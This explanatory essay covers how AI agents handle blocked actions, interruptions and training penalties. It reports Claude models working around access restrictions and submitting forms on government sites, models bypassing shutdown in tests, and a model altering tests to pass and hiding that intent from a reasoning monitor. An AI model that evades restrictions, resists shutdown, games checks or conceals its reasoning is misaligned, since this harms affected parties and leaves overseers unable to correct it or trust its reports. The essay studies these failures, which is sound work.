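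The software around an agent can block a tool call because the agent lacks permission or because a safety filter flags the action as unsafe. A user can stop the agent in mid-task or change its instructions. Developers can also penalise an action in training by deducting reward. The penalty changes how the model acts later, as takeover penalties do for robots, but does not block the action at the time.

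Suppose a user asks an agent for a table of last year's rainfall in twelve cities, and the website for one city demands an access token that the agent does not have. The agent can respond in several ways:

- stop work
- ask the user for a token
- report eleven cities and say that the twelfth is missing
- retry, in case the refusal was a temporary fault
- work around the restriction

An agent blocked from a data source may work around the block harmlessly by finding the same figures on another public website, but getting at the restricted data without a token is not harmless. Retrying makes sense after a dropped connection but not after a refusal. An error message often doesn't show whether something broke or somebody decided to keep the agent out, and a model that was rewarded in training for getting past faults may treat a refusal as another fault.

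Engineers can also design the system to end the task when it blocks an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories) that monitors for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so the agent can't try another route. After an ordinary refusal, the task continues and the model's training largely determines what happens next. Because a false alarm stops legitimate work, ending the task suits actions that are rarely innocent.

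### Working around a restriction

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing their activity in July 2026 and published some of the results on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the company's own tests and internal work. It groups the incidents into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

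Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency. Most of the cases were what the company calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

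The incident in Fortune's headline fits that description poorly. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. In Fortune's account, the model did not get round any restriction, and its task involved acting on whatever page came up. The tip was false, but the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before submission, which is closer to disregarding a limit.

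Training for task completion could produce this persistence even without any correction. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, and a restriction blocks the permitted route. Stopping and reporting earn 0, as does asking if training is automated and nobody answers. A workaround that succeeds 30 per cent of the time earns 0.3 points on average, so training favours it.

Developers could award 0.5 points for an honest report that a restriction has blocked the task. Reporting would then score higher than working around the restriction. But it would also score higher, on average, than attempting a difficult, fully permitted task that the agent completes 40 per cent of the time, so the agent would learn to give up too easily. Developers would do better to plant restrictions in some training tasks and award the 0.5 points only in those. Even then, the agent would learn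 to stop only at restrictions that resemble the planted ones.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could control its agents. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian website InternetUA that the company considered its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. If so, it is more likely that training had not yet taught the models to stop at a restriction than that corrections had taught them to evade one.

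The more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, also point to persistence. Anthropic's September assessment found that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task and never attempted to conceal evidence. An agent that had learned to avoid correction would have had reason to conceal it. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product. Persistence can also do serious damage by itself. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, despite acknowledging that real-world harm was more likely.

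A collection of incidents can't show how often agents work around restrictions, because that also requires a count of the times they met a restriction and stopped. Fewer incidents in a later review would not necessarily mean that the training had worked, because agents also have fewer opportunities to cause them when live internet access is switched off.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

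Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave the work in a broken state. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in forty files, and the user stops it after twenty-five. The program no longer runs, because the changed files don't match the others. Stopping the agent does not undo its changes, just as switching off the autopilot at Nagoya did not move the stabiliser back. A good agent would list the unfinished files or offer to reverse the changes, rather than halt instantly and silently.

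Experiments have mostly examined a simpler case. Reasoning models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone breaks into that working. They first let a model finish a problem, so that they knew the full length of its reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off at a chosen fraction *X* of that length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. If the full reasoning took 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and *X* was 0.3, the model kept its first 3,000 tokens and went on from there. The researchers measured

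*A*(*X*) = the probability that the final answer is correct after an interruption at *X*

and also counted how many tokens the model produced after the interruption.

The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming. One model took more than six minutes on average to solve a programming problem, so a user might well want to interrupt it. The main tests used three models with public parameters: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Each type of interruption caused a different kind of failure.

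| Interruption | Failure | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reasoning and answer now | "Reasoning leakage": the reasoning continues inside the answer | Answers ten times as long |
| Answer faster | "Panic": the model abandons its reasoning almost at once | Accuracy down by 30% |
| A correction to the problem | "Self-doubt": the model questions the correction and carries on with the original problem | Accuracy down by 60% |

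Stopping the reasoning early usually made answers less accurate. More surprisingly, early stops on hard problems often led to long answers that contained the reasoning the model was supposed to have ended. In programming tasks, models put it in code comments, even when the researchers had forced them to start writing code immediately. A user who sees the reasoning phase close may therefore think that the model has stopped reasoning when it is still reasoning in its answer.

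The request to hurry worked well on easy problems. On harder ones, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes ended their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues called it panic when a model used less than 1 per cent of its remaining token allowance before it stopped reasoning. Panic accounted for up to 80 per cent of the lost accuracy. When the request came 90 per cent of the way through, models sometimes produced more text than they would have without it, because they spent tokens responding to it.

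Corrections caused the largest losses, especially when they arrived late in the reasoning. In one programming problem, the model first read that a jury would award scores from 0 upwards, and then received a correction saying that scores started at 1. The model went back and forth between the two statements instead of adopting the correction. The researchers had told the models in advance to expect updates. To check that the models were not remembering published answers, they also gave them the altered problems without the corrections, and the models almost never produced the original answers.

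After the correction, Wu and colleagues inserted a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets, but losses remained on competition mathematics and programming. Continuing after a correction usually took less reasoning in total than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110 per cent of its original reasoning.

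The inserted sentences work by stopping the model from checking whether a correction is genuine, but that check is sometimes useful. An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and some of that text may be disguised as an instruction from the user. A model that accepts any correction labelled as verified would be easy to hijack. A safer design would deliver corrections through a channel that only the user can write to, so that the model doesn't have to judge from their wording whether they are genuine. In the experiments, corrections with the added sentences worked slightly less well in a new user message than inside the model's own reasoning, but in both places they worked better than corrections without those sentences.

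The problem persisted with larger models and with shorter reasoning. Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters both responded appropriately to corrections, while one with 1.7 billion struggled even on school arithmetic. But after a hard stop, larger models did clearly better only on competition problems. A technique that makes models reason in brief notes raised the panic rate on competition mathematics from 3.8 to 13.1 per cent when the request to hurry came 30 per cent of the way through.

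These failures do not show that the models had learned to resist interruption. Wu and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not compare models trained with and without interruptions. A model that has rarely been interrupted may mishandle an interruption, just as the pilots of Air France 447 mishandled an unfamiliar autopilot disconnection. The experiments also used a single interruption in a problem with no tools or files, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would respond after changing twenty-five of forty files.

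In shutdown tests, researchers tell a model partway through a task that it is about to be switched off, and some models have bypassed the shutdown. The main objection is that researchers also instruct the model to finish the task, so the result may reflect how it prioritises conflicting instructions rather than a tendency to avoid shutdown.

### Penalising what a model writes

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether a penalty can teach a language model to hide what it is doing. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could earn the reward without doing the work, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passed. A second model read the first model's reasoning, and in some training runs the researchers deducted reward when the second model found signs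 of an intention to cheat. The penalty stopped some of the cheating but not most of it, and the model learned to leave its intention out of its reasoning.

An invented example shows why this can happen. An agent earns 1 point for passing a task. A shortcut always passes, while an honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time. In one scheme, developers deduct 0.8 points whenever the agent mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. In another, they ignore the reasoning and inspect the finished code. They catch 70 per cent of shortcuts this way and deduct 1 point for each.

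| What the model does | Average score, penalty on reasoning | Average score, penalty on code |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut without discussing it | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it when the penalty is on its reasoning, and by making an honest attempt when the penalty is on its code, even though the code inspection misses almost a third of shortcuts. Penalising the reasoning can fail even if the model does not plan to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever text precedes a high score, and reasoning that omits the shortcut precedes higher scores than reasoning that mentions it.

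Anyone who relies on the written reasoning will then overestimate the improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mentions 90 of them in its written reasoning. After the penalty, it takes 60 and mentions 30. The mentioned shortcuts have fallen by two-thirds, but the total has fallen by only 40 per cent, and the unmentioned ones have tripled from 10 to 30.

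This is the same problem as a falling takeover rate in a car whose safety driver misses slow faults, but here an experiment has shown it happening. Baker and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty, so they could tell that the penalty caused the model to hide its intentions. They recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find shortcuts, as long as nothing they find there affects the reward.

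Keeping a model's chain of thought separate from its training signal has proved difficult. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes. This was at least the second independent such incident at the company. Redwood argues that these failures would be far more dangerous with more powerful systems, especially as developers hand more of the work to AI and humans oversee it less closely. Exposure makes a model's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of why it acted, though it does not itself prove that the model learned to leave things out.

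Wu and colleagues' proposed remedy for interruptions carries the same risk. They suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt. Developers could detect leakage from the length of an answer, but Wu and colleagues identified self-doubt by having a second model read the reasoning. A penalty based on the second model's assessment might produce models that ignore a correction without writing down any doubts about it. Rewarding only the correct answer to the corrected problem would avoid this.

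Users' reactions can distort training too, even if nobody reads the reasoning. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on live use. An edit that the user keeps scores 1 point, an edit that the user stops or undoes scores −1, and a question scores 0. If the user would keep an edit 40 per cent of the time, the edit scores −0.2 on average, so the assistant learns to ask a question instead. Asking is sensible when the answer would improve the edit, but a pointless question also scores 0, so the assistant could avoid being stopped by asking about every difficult request and never attempting one. Interruptions would fall while users got less done, much as the simulated lander avoided interventions by never landing. To detect this, the company would have to track how many requests end in working code as well as how often users step in.

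### Separating persistence from avoidance

Of these cases, only OpenAI's experiment shows that a training penalty changed a model's behaviour. The workarounds in Anthropic's review may be ordinary persistence, since a model rewarded for finishing tasks could produce them without having been corrected. If so, more training on when to stop might reduce them. If an agent had instead learned to avoid correction, further penalties might make it harder to catch.

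A developer could begin to separate these explanations by repeatedly giving an agent the same blocked task, with and without a clear notice that a person will review every action. If the agent worked around the restriction in 30 per cent of runs in both cases, persistence would be enough to explain this. If the rate were 5 per cent with the notice and 30 per cent without it, the agent's behaviour would depend on the chance of being corrected.

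Even that result would not show that correction during training was the cause, because a model can also learn from human writing that people behave better when someone is watching. To test this, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with penalties for the workarounds that a monitor detects and one without, and compare how they respond to the notice. They would also need to count workarounds from a complete record of tool calls, since the agent's own reports and reasoning might omit them. A model may still recognise both versions of the task as tests and act as though someone were watching each time, which would hide any difference between its behaviour in the two versions.
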